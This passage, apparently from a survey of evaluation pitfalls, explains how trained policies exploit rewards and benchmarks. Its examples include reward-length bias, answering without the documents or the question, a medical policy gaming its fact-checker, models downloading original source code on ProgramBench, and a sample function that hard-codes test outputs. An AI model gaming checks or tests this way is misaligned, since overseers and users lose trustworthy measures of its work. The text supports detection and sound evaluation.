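Newer reward models no longer consistently favor longer answers, and some favor shorter ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each problem they wrote a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise correct answer (171) and a wordy correct answer (477). An unbiased model should score the correct answer above the wrong one equally often in either form. An older model did so more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models did so less often when it was wordy, sometimes scoring the wrong answer higher. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

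In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) used one of the overcorrected models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, to train Qwen3-8B for conversation, and Qwen3-8B's answers still became much longer. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, the average answer grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, and the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. With a reward that discouraged unnecessary length, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens, so the gain did not require the extra length. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary training nearly tripled answer length on AlpacaEval and lowered the score from 40.1 to 33.9.

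A reward model that penalizes wordy mathematics can thus still encourage long conversational answers, so the investigator has to test it on the task the policy is training for. The test should also compare answers to the same prompt, because the policy chooses among those. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, re-tested a published correction that reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to all prompts. When they compared answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected reward models favored shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger correlation with length than before the correction.

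### Length effects in current judges

The evidence on model judges is also mixed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) finds that 21 judges had almost no preference for wordy answers on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, but warns that other tasks or instructions could give different results. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that most of its five judges favored longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 favored concise ones. All five usually preferred a complete answer to a truncated one, with accuracies of 88% to 100%, so a preference for concise answers did not prevent a judge from detecting missing content. For judges that handle both images and text, *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) finds that wordiness distorts verdicts more than the order of the answers does.

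A correlation between length and score can suggest a bias that isn't there. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six judges scored answers against a list of criteria. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with typical correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But two models whose answers averaged about 230 and 520 characters had almost equal mean scores, 0.875 and 0.868. Longer answers to a question scored higher because they met more criteria. Singhal and colleagues' correlations could have a similar explanation, so their length-matched comparison and length-only training are stronger evidence.

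### Policies that become too short

Developers now often penalize length, especially in reasoning models, where long answers take a lot of compute. This can produce the opposite rule, "answer as briefly as possible". *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) gives an example with a small Llama model on grade-school mathematics. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.005 per token. After 50 steps, the average answer had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. By that formula, the average reward on these test problems rose from 0.147 to 0.209, because the reduction in the length penalty was larger than the loss from wrong answers.

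Li and colleagues trace such failures to subtracting the penalty. If every attempt at a hard problem is wrong, subtraction still gives the shortest attempt the highest reward, so the policy learns to be brief without learning to solve the problem. They multiply the reward instead:

adjusted reward = R / (1 + α × length / average length)

A wrong answer (R = 0) then gets no reward at any length. With the chosen α of 0.33, a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, and one twice as long keeps 60%. On the 2024 AIME competition, training with this reward raised a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 52.4% to 60.1% and cut its average answer from 13,213 tokens to 7,923. Ordinary training reached 57.1% with an average of 11,079 tokens.

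NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) instead attributes the loss of accuracy to poor optimization and keeps a very simple penalty, cutting off answers at a fixed length. It reports answers over 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than earlier methods. When Li and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter DLER model, it scored slightly higher than its starting model on the 500 standard mathematics problems (93.2% against 92.1%) but lower on the harder AIME problems (49.5% against 52.4%), a loss that an average over easy problems could hide.

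Answers can also shrink without a length penalty, as in the one-problem run described earlier. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports that responses on one task shrank almost to nothing when the reward depended only on the final result. When the reward also scored the reasoning but had no length penalty, responses grew until training became unstable.

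Even a modest reduction in answer length can have side effects. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions with penalties of different strengths, using four random seeds for each. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed the damage. The penalty caused these changes, since training without it left confidence and trivia accuracy at their original levels.

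Lamparth and colleagues argue that expressions of doubt take up tokens and reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty trains the policy more strongly to drop them. They reviewed 30 published attempts to correct reward biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out that one bias had replaced another. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring the outputs' length, confidence, correctness and agreement with the user's opinions.

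## Question answering: ignoring the question or the documents

A question-answering policy usually receives a question and other material, such as a passage, retrieved documents or answer choices. It can score well while ignoring one of these parts, for instance by answering from memory or picking whichever choice sounds most plausible. An average score on complete inputs can't reveal this, so the investigator has to remove or replace one part at a time and check whether the answers change.

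### A leading system that ignored its documents

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) describe their system, which led the public leaderboard for ELI5. The dataset contains open-ended questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" that call for answers about a paragraph long. For each question, a retriever selected seven Wikipedia passages, and a language model wrote an answer from the question and those passages.

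To test whether the passages helped, Krishna and colleagues gave the finished model random Wikipedia passages instead. Its average ROUGE-L score fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. ROUGE-L is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both an answer and a reference, even with other words in between.

Volunteers also compared pairs of answers, shown in random order. The researchers ran these comparisons at two sampling settings, one of which produced more varied text.

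| Comparison | Prefer retrieved | Prefer the other | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved or random passages, less varied | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Retrieved or random passages, more varied | 31% | 37% | 32% |
| Retrieved passages or human reference, less varied | 14% | 68% | 18% |
| Retrieved passages or human reference, more varied | 17% | 72% | 11% |

Of 362 ratings across both settings, 130 favored the answers written from retrieved passages and 127 favored the answers written from random passages. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the test could have missed a mild preference. Most of the volunteers were computer science students, often unfamiliar with the topics. Still, they clearly preferred the human references, so they could recognize a large difference in quality.

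The wording of the answers also suggests that the model made little use of the retrieved passages. Answers written from the retrieved passages shared 52.3% of their words with those passages. Answers written from random passages shared 51.2% of their words with the same retrieved passages, even though the model hadn't seen them. When Krishna and colleagues counted only nouns and numbers that weren't in the question, the shares were 34.4% and 31.7%. The retrieved passages therefore seem to have had a slight effect on the wording and no detectable effect on quality.

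Ignoring the passages and answering from memory is a serious failure, because a reader would assume that the passages supported the answer. It is not collapse in the strict sense, though, because answering open questions this way takes far more than a rule of a few lines.

### Why repeating the question scored so well

Krishna and colleagues also scored two rules, one that repeats the question five times and one that gives the answer to a random training question.

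| Answer | ROUGE-L on validation questions |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier retrieval system | 16.1 |
| Random training answer | 16.2 |
| BART with a retriever, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| Question repeated five times | 20.0 |
| Longest answer to any of the 7 most similar training questions | 21.1 |
| Longest human reference | 21.2 |
| The leading system | 24.4 |
| Best-scoring answer to any of those 7 training questions | 28.5 |

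Repeating the question beat both earlier systems, but on the leaderboard's hidden test questions it scored 16.9, above RAG's 14.1 and just below the 17.4 of BART with a retriever.

Several features of the metric and the task helped these rules score competitively. A question usually contains names and terms that a good answer also contains. Longer outputs tend to score higher on ROUGE-L, which is why the rule repeats the question. A random training answer has the forum's usual style and phrasing. A question such as "What causes traffic?" has many good answers, which may share few words. The longest human reference scored only 21.2 against the other references.

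The leading system outscored that reference by more than three points, although people preferred the reference by 68% to 14%, so a higher score on this metric is not evidence of a better answer. The headroom share is also unreliable. With the repeated question as the baseline, the system's share is 52% if the oracle is the best training answer and 367% if the oracle is the longest human reference.

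Overlap between training and test questions may explain how the system managed without documents. Annotators compared 300 validation questions with the seven most similar training questions for each. They found at least one paraphrase for 81% of the validation questions and a question on a similar topic for all of them, so a model could have learned many of the answers in training. However, the system scored 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase and 24.8 on the 53 without one. These scores don't show that memorization helped, but the metric is too insensitive to rule it out.

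As a second cause, Krishna and colleagues suggest that the training data gave the model little reason to rely on the retrieved passages, because the human references shared about as many words with those passages as the system's answers did.

### Running a random-document test today

Current systems can depend heavily on their documents. In *CUE-R* (2026), Qwen-3 8B answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. It got 58% right with retrieved documents and 22% without any, when it could rely only on memory and guessing. Retrieval therefore added 36 points.

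A no-document test and a random-document test can give different results because irrelevant text can itself affect performance. *The Powerless Noise* (2026) finds that adding random documents to the retrieved ones generally improved performance in a realistic retrieval setting. A policy might therefore do better with random documents than with none, even though their content gave it no useful information. The investigator should run both tests, using random documents that match the number and length of those in normal use.

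If the score doesn't drop in either case, the policy may still be answering from memory and using the documents only to confirm its answer. Changing a fact in the documents helps to test for this. If a retrieved passage gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened, the investigator can change the year to 1947 throughout the passage and ask when the bridge opened. A policy that reads the passage should answer 1947 or point out the conflict, while one that relies on memory will still answer 1932.

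### Partial-input tests

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested models on questions about passages with part of the input missing, as researchers had already done for natural language inference and questions about images. They pointed out that many datasets had been released without anyone reporting how well a model could do while ignoring the question or the passage.

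For the passage-only test, they kept each passage with its answer but assigned the questions at random. For the question-only test, they randomized the passages. Where the model had to choose its answer from the passage, they scattered the candidate answers among random words. They then trained existing types of model on the altered data. In the first three datasets below, the model has to fill in a missing word or name, and the scores are accuracies. SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, is scored by F1, which here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the reference.

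| Dataset | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's Book Test, names | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Who-did-What | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| CNN | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| SQuAD | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On Who-did-What, a model that was never given the right question still scored 52.2%, compared with about 29% for guessing among an average of 3.5 candidates. In bAbI, a set of 20 artificial tasks, a question-only model scored 91% on one task where the full model scored 93%. On another, the passage-only model scored 60% and the full model only 39%, so the full model's score was a poor indicator of what that task required.

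Kaushik and Lipton regard SQuAD as unusually well designed, and its passage-only score supports their view. The question-only score is less informative because the model had to pick a span from a mix of random words and answers to other questions. It could have failed even if the question had given away the answer.

An investigator can also run the finished policy, without retraining it, on inputs that lack the question or the documents. This shows whether that policy can succeed without the missing part, while training a new model on such inputs shows whether the data allow a shortcut. Neither test shows that the policy ignores the part when it is present.

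### Answers that always come first

Position can be a shortcut in question answering, as it is in news summarization. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) studied extractive question answering, in which the model marks where the answer starts and ends in a passage. They kept only the 28,263 of SQuAD's 87,599 training questions whose answers were in the passage's first sentence. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, on this subset and tested it on ordinary questions.

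| BERT's training data | F1, answer in first sentence | F1, answer elsewhere | F1, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-sentence answers only | 85.8 | 12.1 | 37.5 |
| First-sentence answers only, with a correction | 85.2 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| Full training set | 88.7 | 88.6 | 88.6 |

If all the test answers had also been in the first sentence, the biased model would have scored 85.8 and appeared sound. It scored 12.1 on the disagreement set, the 6,933 questions whose answers were elsewhere.

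Two control runs rule out other explanations. A model trained on a random sample of the same size scored 85.1 overall, so the subset was large enough. A model trained on the passages with first-sentence answers, but with their sentences shuffled, scored 81.9, so those questions could teach a model to find answers anywhere once the answers' position was no longer predictable.

The correction works by giving the model a ready-made version of the rule during training. If pᵢ is the model's probability for position i and bᵢ is the probability that the rule gives it, training uses

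combined probability of i ∝ pᵢ × bᵢ^g

where g sets the weight of the rule. Suppose the answer is in the first of two sentences. The model finds both equally likely, and the rule gives them 0.9 and 0.1. With g = 1, the combined probability of the first sentence is already 0.9, and with g = 2 it is about 0.99. The model therefore gains little by learning the rule itself, and training mostly rewards it for finding the right words within the sentence. At test time, Ko and colleagues drop the rule and use only the model's own probabilities. A fixed weight of 1 raised the overall score only to 42.2. The version in the table learned the weight for each example, and it averaged 7.4.

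The last row of the table shows how artificial the training subset was. In the full training set, nearly a third of the answers are in the first sentence, but the model trained on that full set did equally well on both kinds of question.

### Answering from the choices alone

In a multiple-choice test, the investigator can hide the question and show the model only the answer choices. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) tested 12 language models this way on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All 12 scored well above chance. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, GPT-5 chose the right answer 55.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

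Reasoning before answering significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the complete input, but in only 15 when they saw just the answer choices. Raising GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort made its reasoning longer but only slightly increased its accuracy when it saw just the choices.

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks. With only the choices, every reasoning model did better than every model without built-in reasoning, and the best was 13 points above chance. They also measured how much the choices help when the question is present. If A is the accuracy with k choices and F is the accuracy when the model writes its own answer, then

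exploitation = (A − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k

A model that answers 60% of questions correctly without seeing the answer choices could reach 70% by guessing among four choices on the rest. If it reaches 90% with the choices, its exploitation is the 20-point difference, or 0.20.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the choices before reasoning. One innocent explanation is that a model works out a slightly wrong answer and then picks the nearest choice. This happened in about 23% of the questions that reasoning models answered correctly only with choices. Strict grading may account for some of the rest, because the grader rejected numerical answers that had extra, incorrect digits. A model can also use the choices sensibly, for instance by substituting each one into an equation, but this skill won't help a user who has no list of possible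 answers.

In another test, Raman and colleagues sometimes replaced the correct choice with a statement that no other option was correct. Most models scored lower when the original answer was missing. With the question hidden, the reasoning models' lead over the others shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. These models may partly have been guessing that the options had been altered, since they chose the new statement 56% of the time although it was correct only 25% of the time.

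The cleanest remedy is to show the model the choices only after it has reasoned about the question. This doesn't fully work for models that always reason before replying, because they can reason again once they see the choices. Adding harder choices doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Most models were less able to exploit the choices in MMLU-Pro, which has ten per question, than those in the original MMLU, which has four, but nearly all of them still benefited somewhat from the choices.

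### Legal questions screened with one model

Another apparent remedy is to delete every question that a model can answer from the choices alone. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tried this on 11,990 four-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for appellate judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 received each set of choices in eight random orders, without the question. The filter removed every question that Haiku answered correctly at least five times. This left 8,128 questions, on which Haiku scored 20.4%, below chance.

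Other models could still answer many of them. A model that prefers a certain letter may beat 25% by luck, so Ovcharov calculates what each model's habit would earn by itself:

expected score = Σ (share of picks at position j) × (share of correct answers at position j)

| Model | Score from choices alone | Expected from position habit | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 26.5 |
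| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | 10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Llama chose A 92% of the time, and A was correct for 29% of the questions. This explains its score, which could be mistaken for evidence of a shortcut in the wording. None of the other 13 models tested had an excess above 3.1 points.

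A separate test on 400 of the questions put the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content of the choices, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, however strongly it favors one position. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 201%. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12% with the right answer first to 65% with it last, but its total was 143%, so it was responding to the content as well as the position.

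Memory of the published questions doesn't seem to explain the excess. When Ovcharov hid one wrong choice and asked for its exact wording, Gemini 3.1 Pro came very close in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%. But when shown only the choices, neither model did better on the questions it appeared to remember. Searching the text of Ukrainian laws for the choices would have scored only 12.8%.

More likely, strong models recognize which choice states the law correctly. One question is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct choice is to carry out "minor everyday transactions", and one wrong choice has "various" instead of "minor". Someone who knows the civil code could reject the wrong version without reading the question. The choices alone did not help on Swiss law questions from another benchmark, LEXam. Those choices refer to numbered statements in the question, such as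 "i and iii", and GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8% with the question hidden.

Ovcharov also replaced the wrong choices with correct answers to other questions, which lowered Sonnet's choices-only score from 38.6% to 16.8%. The lower score doesn't show that the shortcut is gone, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer could find it by reversing its preferences. Screening with several models from different companies would probably work better, but it would remove more questions.

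### Does success without the question show a shortcut?

When a model answers correctly from the choices alone, the usual interpretation is that it relied on superficial cues, so the benchmark doesn't measure the knowledge it claims to. Balepur and colleagues reply that the model may have worked out the missing question and then answered it. Suppose the choices are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model could pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shallow cue. It could also infer that the question is about recycling, which requires some of the knowledge the question was meant to test.

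One study examined 180 reasoning traces, the text that models write before answering, from ARC items with the question hidden. In some traces, the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. In others, they relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Shallow cues were more common in traces that led to wrong answers. When a trace included a guess at the question, the guess matched the real one in 83% of traces with right answers and 9% of those with wrong answers. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

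These percentages show that a model can infer the question, but not how often doing so led it to the right answer. They exclude traces in which the model didn't guess the question. Causation may also run the other way. A model can pick the right choice from a shallow cue and then write a question to fit it, and that question is more likely to match the real one than a question written to fit a wrong choice. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer, though these traces passed several checks. For example, GPT-5 could predict the chosen answer from the trace more than 90% of the time, and the traces mentioned cues that the researchers had planted in the choices.

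*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) turns the distinction into a test. Three strong models answer from the choices alone and then guess the question, and a judge model compares the guess with the real question. The test flags a shortcut only if the models find the right answer and the guess does not match. On 271 items, GPT-5's judgments about whether the questions matched agreed with human annotations 82% of the time, while always predicting a match would have agreed 64% of the time. The test can't show whether a model inferred the question before or after choosing, because the models give their answer first.

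Editing the answer choices can help show which cue a model relies on. One ARC question is about which object could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat. The choices were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. With the question hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. Balepur and colleagues then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer. The model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out, so its earlier success had depended on finding the item that didn't fit with the others.

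For an investigator testing a policy, it matters more whether the policy uses the question when it is given one. GPT-5.6 scored 95.7% with the question and 52.4% without it on the 400 legal items it saw in both forms, so it clearly used the question. Some models showed much smaller gaps on a set of graduate-level questions when they answered without reasoning, which would justify a closer look.

A direct test keeps the choices and changes the question so that a different choice becomes correct. With the earlier choices, "Which of these can go in a recycling bin?" could become "Which of these belongs in a car engine?" A policy that uses the question will switch from the soda can to motor oil, while one that has collapsed into a choices-only rule will keep its answer. The test works even if the policy can infer the original question from the choices, because that inference now leads to the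 wrong answer.

### A medical policy that outmaneuvered its checker

Rewarding a policy for agreeing with its documents may seem like a way to make it use them. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to answer medical questions with the help of a search tool. A checker, GPT-4o-mini, split each answer into separate claims and compared them with the retrieved passages. The reward was

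R = correctness score × (1 + c) + format penalty

Here c is the average score over all claims. A supported claim scores +1, a neutral one 0 and a contradicted one −1.5, each weighted by the checker's confidence. The correctness score also included a small length bonus that stopped growing at 80 characters.

This formula can favor shorter answers. Suppose the checker is fully confident and an answer contains three supported claims and one contradicted claim. Then c is (3 − 1.5)/4 = 0.375, and the correctness score is multiplied by 1.375. If the policy keeps only one supported claim, the multiplier rises to 2. The shorter answer earns more unless it loses almost a third of its correctness score.

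The policy found this shortcut and then others, as the researchers added one countermeasure after another.

| Training setup | What the policy did | Measure that exposed it | Next countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker only | Average answer fell from 394 to 130 characters | Answer length | Penalty for very short or badly formatted answers |
| With penalty | Answers recovered to 216 characters, but 98% of samples used no search | Searches per question | Bonus of 0.1 for searching |
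| With search bonus | 96.6% of samples searched, but answers shrank to 141 characters | Answer length | Limits on searches, checks and turns, set by question difficulty |
| With limits | 64.4% of answers were in Chinese | Language of the answers | Instruction to respond in English |

The Chinese answers came from a policy trained on English data. Ji and colleagues suggest that answering in Chinese reduced the risk of a contradiction because the checker worked in English. Retraining with the last instruction removed the Chinese answers.

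The paper describes each countermeasure as exposing the next shortcut, but its training curves suggest that the later shortcuts can appear without the countermeasures. In a run without any of them, the checker's reward levelled off at about step 50, answers got shorter at about step 60, searches declined at about step 110, and non-English text increased at about step 140. Someone watching only the reward would have thought the run was successful and had reached its best level early. Detecting the other changes required separate measures of answer length, searches and language.

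A standard quality score would not have helped much more. BERTScore, measured against physician-written answers, was 0.591 for the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini as its checker and 0.600 for a policy that avoided the shortcuts, which was trained with a smaller medical classifier. With one training run each, that difference could be noise. By the checker's measure, the first policy was better, with 86.1% of its claims supported compared with 54.0% for the second.

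A third policy serves as an accidental control because its checker labelled at least 97% of claims neutral and so gave it almost no information. The policy still had a BERTScore of 0.599, compared with 0.538 for the starting model. Nearly all of the gain in BERTScore therefore occurred without a useful checker. Ji and colleagues attribute the gain largely to the procedure around the checker, which made the model produce answers in the required format.

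They conclude that a checker that marks a moderate share of claims as supported is safer than one that marks most of them as supported, but the evidence is mixed. When they used the same medical classifier to train a smaller Qwen3 model, the classifier marked 85.3% of claims as supported, yet the shortcuts did not appear. The share of claims marked as supported therefore doesn't predict on its own whether training will go wrong.

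Another limitation is that the search bonus rewards the policy for searching whether or not the results affect the answer, so a search rate of 96.6% doesn't show that the policy used the results. Replacing them with random passages, as Krishna and colleagues did, would test that directly.

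## Code: unchanged input, retrieved answers and hard-coded tests

A code-repair policy can return its input unchanged. The correct output usually differs from the input by only a few characters, so this rule scores well on any metric that counts shared words, even though it repairs nothing.

### Why unchanged code gets a high BLEU score

This invented function should accept anyone aged 18 or over, but the buggy version rejects people who are exactly 18.

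| | Code | BLEU | Exact match | Works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy input, returned unchanged | `def is_adult(age): return age > 18` | 78 | No | No |
| Reference | `def is_adult(age): return age >= 18` | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Another correct repair | `def is_adult(age): return 18 <= age` | 68 | No | Yes |

BLEU usually combines the shares of the output's single tokens, pairs, triples and four-token sequences that also occur in the reference. It penalizes outputs that are shorter than the reference, which doesn't matter here. If every bracket and operator counts as a token, each version has ten tokens. The buggy input shares 9 of its 10 tokens with the reference, 7 of its 9 pairs, 6 of its 8 triples and 5 of its 7 four-token sequences. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares:

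BLEU = 100 × (9/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 × 5/7)^(1/4) ≈ 78

The other correct repair scores lower than the buggy code because its comparison is in a different order. Returning the input unchanged scores even higher on longer functions. With one wrong token in the middle of a 100-token function, the unchanged input would score about 97.

When every input contains a bug, copying the input scores zero on exact match, but so does the second correct repair. Running the code is the only one of these checks that passes both repairs and fails the buggy code.

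### Published scores for unchanged code

*CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), a collection of programming benchmarks, includes a baseline that returns the input unchanged for the task of repairing Java functions, both short ones (up to 50 tokens) and longer ones (up to 100).

| | BLEU, short | Exact match, short | BLEU, longer | Exact match, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 78.06 | 0% | 90.91 | 0% |
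| LSTM (older neural network) | 76.76 | 10.0% | 72.08 | 2.5% |
| Transformer | 77.21 | 14.7% | 89.25 | 3.7% |
| CodeBERT | 77.42 | 16.4% | 91.07 | 5.2% |

Returning the input unchanged gives a higher BLEU score than all three trained models on short functions and two of them on longer ones. Lu and colleagues rank models on this task by exact match, which keeps a rule that repairs nothing from ranking near the top.

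The low BLEU scores don't show that the models were copying. CodeBERT reproduced the reference for 16.4% of the short functions, but its overall BLEU was still below the rule's. Its other outputs must on the whole have been farther from the reference than the buggy code was, so CodeBERT was making changes, and many of them were bad. On longer functions, its scores would also fit a model that copied most of its inputs, so an investigator would need to look at the outputs.

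Copying is a weak baseline when the output has to look different from the input. In the same collection, returning Java code unchanged as the C# translation scored 18.54 BLEU, while CodeBERT scored 79.92.

Code review falls between these two cases. In *Automating Code Review Activities by Large-Scale Pre-training*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2022) gave models a piece of code with a reviewer's comment and asked for the revised code. The headroom shares here use a perfect BLEU score of 100 as the oracle.

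| | BLEU | Exact match | Headroom share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged input | 58.75 | 0% | 0% |
| T5 | 77.03 | 15.08% | 44% |
| CodeT5 | 80.82 | 24.41% | 54% |
| CodeReviewer | 82.61 | 30.32% | 58% |

All three models clearly did more than copy. Copying scored lower than in CodeXGLUE, probably because the inputs were short excerpts around a change, so the revision affected a larger share of the text.

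In one of their examples, the code checked whether a dialog box was showing before checking that it existed, and the reviewer asked for the opposite order. CodeReviewer swapped the conditions, but CodeT5 kept the order and changed "and" to "or". That change of a few characters barely affects BLEU but makes the code worse.

Researchers rarely report this baseline. *Previously on... Automating Code Review* (Heumüller and Ortmeier, 2025) surveyed 24 articles published from 2015 to 2024 and found that 15 compared their models only with other neural networks or with nothing. Heumüller and Ortmeier slightly overstate the problem when they write that none of the articles on revising code compared BLEU with a no-change baseline, because the CodeReviewer article is one of the 24 and includes the copying row above. Without the baseline, the reported BLEU scores of about 70 to 80 for revised code are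 little evidence that a model improved anything.

Heumüller and Ortmeier also tested a small classifier on a related task, predicting whether a change would draw a reviewer's comment. It used six features, such as the number of added lines and the length of the change, and trained in less than a minute on a laptop. Its F1 score was 65.7, compared with 64.2 for CodeT5 and 71.5 for CodeReviewer. Comparing only the neural networks would not have shown that the size and shape of a change are enough to reach most of CodeReviewer's score.

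### Measures that expose copying

The most direct measure is the share of empty edits, which are outputs that match the input apart from spacing and comments. The investigator compares it with the share of inputs that needed no change. In the earlier example of 100 functions, 80 empty edits were correct, but if every input contains a bug, every empty edit is a failure.

The average number of characters changed is less informative, because a policy that leaves half its inputs unchanged and rewrites the other half can have the same average as one that makes small repairs to every input.

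Another approach builds the no-change baseline into the score. If d is the number of single-character edits between two programs, then

progress = [d(input, reference) − d(output, reference)] / d(input, reference)

This is the headroom share with the unchanged input as the baseline, so an output that moves away from the reference gets a negative score. Heumüller and Ortmeier recommend reporting partial progress of this kind. The score still depends on how the reference is written. In the `is_adult` example, the alternative repair is correct but would score −6, because it is seven edits from the reference and the buggy input is only one edit away.

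Evaluators can also score only the part that has to change. *Enhancing Automated Program Repair through Fine-tuning and Prompt Engineering* (Paul, Hossain and colleagues, 2023) uses two datasets of bugs that reviewers had found. In one, the target output is the whole corrected function. In the other, markers in the input enclose the faulty snippet and the target is only its replacement, so copying the surrounding code doesn't raise the score. The markers also show the model where to make the change, but it can still return the snippet unchanged.

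Code can be scored without a reference by running it against tests. Shirafuji and colleagues scored repairs of students' faulty answers to introductory programming exercises this way. In the table, a neural network gets credit for a repair if any of 100 attempts passes the hidden tests, while each rule gets one attempt.

| | Exact match | Programs repaired | Average characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
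| Unchanged input | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Nearest stored solution | 8.46% | 100% | 37.50 |
| Older neural network | 24.35% | 62.58% | 13.36 |
| Fine-tuned CodeT5 | 44.48% | 91.95% | 8.54 |

Returning the input unchanged never works, yet it scored 90.80 BLEU, far above the 66.25 for returning the nearest stored solution, which always works. The older network could repair most of the programs but scored 88.67, lower than the unchanged input.

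### Returning a stored solution

The retrieval rule described earlier returns the most similar correct program for the same exercise. It always finds one because the researchers shuffled their 58,362 pairs of faulty and corrected programs, which covered only 44 exercises, and put 90% into training. That left an average of nearly 1,200 training pairs per exercise, and every exercise in the test set had stored solutions. If one student submitted several faulty versions before a correct one, each version formed a pair with the same correct program, so that program could appear in both the training and test sets. This may explain some of the rule's exact matches.

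CodeT5's working repairs changed only 8.31 characters on average, so it was not simply pasting in stored programs. But it received the faulty program without the text of the exercise. It probably worked out what the program was supposed to do partly from having seen the same exercise in training, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would repair programs for new exercises. To measure that, the investigator should keep all solutions to an exercise on the same side of the training-test split. The retrieval rule then has no stored solution to the exercise being tested. If the policy's score falls nearly as far as the rule's, the policy was relying on familiar exercises.

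The equivalent for code from real projects is to split the data by project, as Li and colleagues did, or by date. Successive versions of a file resemble one another, so a random split can put one version in the training set and the next in the test set. Heumüller and Ortmeier recommend testing only on changes made after those in the training data. They found just one article that explicitly discussed the problem.

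Retrieval can also beat a trained model without such an obvious leak. Their survey describes CommentFinder, which finds the most similar code in a database and returns the comment a reviewer wrote about it. It produced 32% more exact matches than a transformer trained on the same data. But the task was still unsolved, since no system in the survey matched more than about 3% of human comments on its first try.

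Current models can retrieve answers from the internet as well as from training data. *ProgramBench* (2026) asks them to rebuild existing programs from scratch. When the researchers allowed internet access, the share of runs they flagged for cheating ranged from 1% for GPT 5 mini to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In most flagged cases, the model had looked up the original source code, for instance by downloading the project or installing it as a package. Model judges disagreed on 16% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the model, because using published packages is often a normal part of programming. The researchers eventually blocked internet access.

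### Programs that list the expected outputs

Another simple rule, for a policy that can see the tests or infer them from feedback, is to write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. Some models did this when they listed eastbound trains instead of giving a logical rule. Suppose the task is to count the vowels in a word, and the visible tests expect 2 for "apple", 4 for "queue" and 0 for "sky".

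```
def count_vowels(word):
    answers = {"apple": 2, "queue": 4}
    if word in answers:
        return answers[word]
    return 0
```

This function passes all three tests without looking at a single vowel. These checks can expose it:

| Check | Example | Hard-coded function | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | "rhythm" | 0 | 0 |
| Held-out test | "banana" | 0 | 3 |
| Fresh random input, compared with a trusted solution | "oegua" | 0 | 4 |
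| Visible input with its vowels replaced | "apple" becomes "oppla" | 2, then 0 | 2 both times |

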